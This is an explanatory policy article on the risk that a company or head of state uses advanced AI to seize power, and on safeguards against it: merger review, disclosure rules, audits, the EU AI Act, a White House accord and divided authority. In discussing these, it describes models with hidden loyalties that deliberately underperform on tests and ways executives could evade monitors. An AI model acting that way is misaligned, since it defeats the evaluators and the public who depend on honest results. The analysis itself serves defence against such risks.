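In a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar described a possible result in which elections continue, but parties choose candidates with the help of biased AI, and the candidates compete over who offers the best state benefits. Meanwhile, a small group of company owners decides foreign policy and what the country invests in. Hadshar would not be very worried about power concentration this extreme if AI stayed at its present level.

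### Whether others would stop it

Almost everyone, including most people who are powerful today, would lose if a tiny group took power. Generals, judges, legislators and the owners of rival companies have reasons to resist, and together they control far more money and force than any AI company. Hadshar considers this the strongest objection to her view.

Her main reply is that they might not act in time. Checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed. An appeals court took almost seven months to rule on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. If AI were progressing ten times as fast as today, it would in that time make more than five years' progress at today's pace. People may also not know they need to act, because company leaders can keep their AI's abilities and their deals with officials secret. Even if some information came out, war or unemployment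 could distract people from it, and AI could make many of the current elite so rich that they would see little reason to resist.

This reply is stronger against a fast takeover than a slow one. If a company needed ten years to make a government dependent on it, secrecy would have to last through several elections and many changes of staff. Hadshar answers that people may still fail to notice, because a permanent shift of power can look like ordinary corruption at first. Her point is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because ordinary lobbying would look the same whether or not it was the start of such a shift.

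Another objection is that power needs physical resources. A data centre depends on an electricity supply, its owner has to buy chips from other companies, and the police can enter the building. Even a brilliant plan for a drone army is useless without factories. This is a good argument against the idea that a company could quickly arm itself in secret. In Forethought's scenario for such a coup, the company first earns trillions of dollars and builds a large base of factories and robots, which would be hard to hide. The objection is weaker against hacking to take over existing weapons, and weakest against a coup by a head of state, who already commands an army.

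Governments can also regulate a company or seize it. To do so in time, they would have to know what the company's AI could do and be able to manage without the company's cooperation. But seizing the company would give its lead to the officials who seized it. 80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make a takeover by a company less likely but a takeover by officials more likely. A safeguard therefore has to limit both risks.

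The problem also might not arise. The self-improvement loop may be too weak to give anyone a large lead, or people who wanted to seize power might hesitate to use AI they did not trust to stay loyal to them.

### Merger review

Merger review applies before any of the five steps, when a company tries to get ahead by buying others. In the United States, Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before large mergers, as Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* explains.

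A merger between companies with the same controlling owner can be exempt from the notice requirement. Under the rule that FTC staff apply, a deal is exempt if the buyer and the company it buys are legally the same "person", which usually means that one owner holds at least 50 percent of the voting shares in each. For example, if someone held 60 percent of the votes in a rocket company and 55 percent in an AI company, the rocket company could buy the AI company without notifying anyone. But FTC staff refused the exemption in a case where the owner controlled one of the companies only through a right to appoint half of its directors.

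Consilium Law, a legal website, applies this rule to SpaceX's purchase of xAI. The deal created a company worth $1.25 trillion, thousands of times the size at which a merger can require notice. But if Elon Musk was the ultimate parent of both companies, they did not have to file. The FTC did review the purchase of Mesh Optical Technologies, an outside company, and cleared it in June 2026. FTC records list Musk himself as the buyer, according to PYMNTS.

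The exemption makes sense if the aim is to protect competition, because two companies under one owner are unlikely to compete hard anyway. It is harder to justify when the concern is political power, since the merger can still pool chips, data and contracts that the companies used to manage separately. Lenders may treat such deals similarly. An analyst in NDTV's *The Sale Of xAI Comes With Tax, Financial And Legal Benefits* presumes that xAI's debt terms counted SpaceX as an affiliate of Musk, so the sale was not a change of control.

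The exemption covers only the notice. The authorities could still challenge a deal under the Clayton Act, but they would have to find out about it themselves and show that it harms competition.

A merger of SpaceX and Tesla would be harder to exempt, because Musk holds well under half of Tesla's shares. In October 2026, both boards formed special committees, SpaceX's to consider a merger and Tesla's to explore closer ties, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. In *SpaceX-Tesla merger could face antitrust scrutiny* (Gold, 2026), a former Justice Department official said that the legal risks were real, but that regulators tend to see mergers between companies at different stages of a supply chain as good for competition. The deal would also very likely need European Union approval, according to *Musk was asked why Tesla and SpaceX are still separate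 companies* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Merger review would be most useful against a merger of two leading AI companies, which clearly compete. It would not cover a company that got ahead through its own research or by renting chips. A company might automate its research and outpace all its competitors without ever buying another company.

### Disclosure of internal use

Requiring a company to report what its unreleased AI can do would make it harder for its leaders to gain exclusive access in secret. Disclosure would interrupt the third step and address part of Hadshar's argument about secrecy. In April 2025, Forethought noted that no law required companies to tell the public about the abilities of models they used only internally. Later that year, California passed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal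 use. The public does not receive these summaries.

Reports on what a company's AI can do do not show who is using it, so Forethought wants companies to also report who uses their models, for what purpose and with how much computing power. Trusted outsiders, including legislators from all major parties, would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted version. The reports could reveal a team with unusual access or a large project that nobody can explain. But an executive might still hide a use of 1 percent of the computing power by disguising it as routine testing.

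Disclosure also relies on companies to describe themselves accurately. METR concluded that Anthropic's August 2026 public risk report understated how much the company's progress had sped up. And if a model were secretly loyal to an executive, it could deliberately do badly on tests, which would make even an honest report wrong.

### Outside evaluators and mandatory audits

Evaluators who work inside a company can check its reports. They can talk to researchers, examine unreleased models and measure whether the company is pulling ahead. Their findings would give governments and rivals a warning at the second step. METR's study of Anthropic showed that this is possible, but it also showed how much evaluators depend on the company's permission to examine and publish evidence.

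METR was studying the speed of research, not whether executives could misuse the results, so an evaluator looking for hidden loyalties in a model would need different evidence. Forethought recommends giving evaluators access to the model's internals, training data, training code and the record of changes to that code. With less access, an evaluator could only question the model, and its answers might not reveal a hidden loyalty.

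Illinois SB 315 concerns mandatory audits, which would make it harder for a company to refuse the check. Their value depends on what the auditor can examine, who chooses the auditor, and how often audits take place. At Anthropic's recent pace of about one new model every six weeks, an auditor who examined one model a year would miss seven or eight others. Faster research would make this problem worse. Even when an audit finds a problem, no one may have the power to fix it unless the law lets a regulator stop the company from using the model.

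The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more power over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. As adopted in 2024, the Act allowed the Commission to start fining the companies that make these models in August 2026. These powers could help prevent European governments and businesses from becoming dependent on a dangerous model.

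The EU AI Act's rules would do less to stop a takeover that began inside an American company. The Act mainly covers models on the European market, so it is less clear how far the rules apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and those systems matter most for a coup. A company with a decisive lead might even decide it could do without European customers.

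### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. The one-page accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

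Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an outside auditor or evaluator, and has an independent committee of its board oversee the whole process. The accord does not provide for a single way of testing or a common auditor appointed by the government.

The companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim for a first review by their board committees by then. The Super Intelligence Force, a new group of senior officials, should deliver a report on the risks and opportunities of AI at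 the beginning of February. It has 120 days to write the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

The accord mostly concerns AI that does something its company did not intend, such as breaking into another computer system. In a power grab, the AI might do what the chief executive wanted. An outside auditor could still notice unusual access, and a board committee could ask the chief executive to explain it. But each company chooses its own auditor, and an owner with most of the votes can usually replace the board. The accord would be a stronger safeguard at the third step if the auditors also had to check how executives use the models and could report directly to Congress.

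### Splitting authority

A company can make the third step harder by ensuring that no one can change or use its best AI alone. Forethought recommends that different teams of people control different stages of development, even after AI can do all the work. Several people would review the code and approve any large use of computing power. The company would also log how its staff use the models, and people outside the executives' control would read the logs.

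When a secret project needs several people's approval, who appoints them matters more than how many there are. Suppose three people must approve the project, and each has a 10 percent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all three approve is 0.1 percent. If the chief executive chose all three for their personal loyalty, the chance could be close to 100 percent.

To detect tampering, a company can compute a digital fingerprint of a model right after training and store the fingerprint in several places. If someone alters the model, its fingerprint will no longer match. But a fingerprint cannot reveal a loyalty that someone added during training, so the company also has to protect the training process. It can train the AI systems that do its research to refuse requests to hide loyalties or bypass security. This is difficult because people who study hidden loyalties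 have good reasons to create them in experiments.

If auditors, legislators and the people who defend important computer systems outside the company could use equally strong AI, a few executives would have less of an advantage over them. Access to dangerous abilities would still need limits. Forethought suggests giving hacking abilities first to people who secure critical systems, and monitoring how those people use them.

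These checks slow researchers down, so a company in a race may drop them. A chief executive or a president could also remove them on purpose. Forethought still expects the checks to help, because some leaders might seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. A leader who first had to dismiss an auditor and rewrite the security rules would have to act more openly, and other people would have more time to object.

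A government could also misuse the AI, so authority within the company is only part of the problem. To limit this risk, armies could buy autonomous weapons from several suppliers and put different groups of weapons under different officers. But if all of those suppliers used the same company's AI to design their weapons, a hidden loyalty in that AI could still be built into weapons across the whole army.
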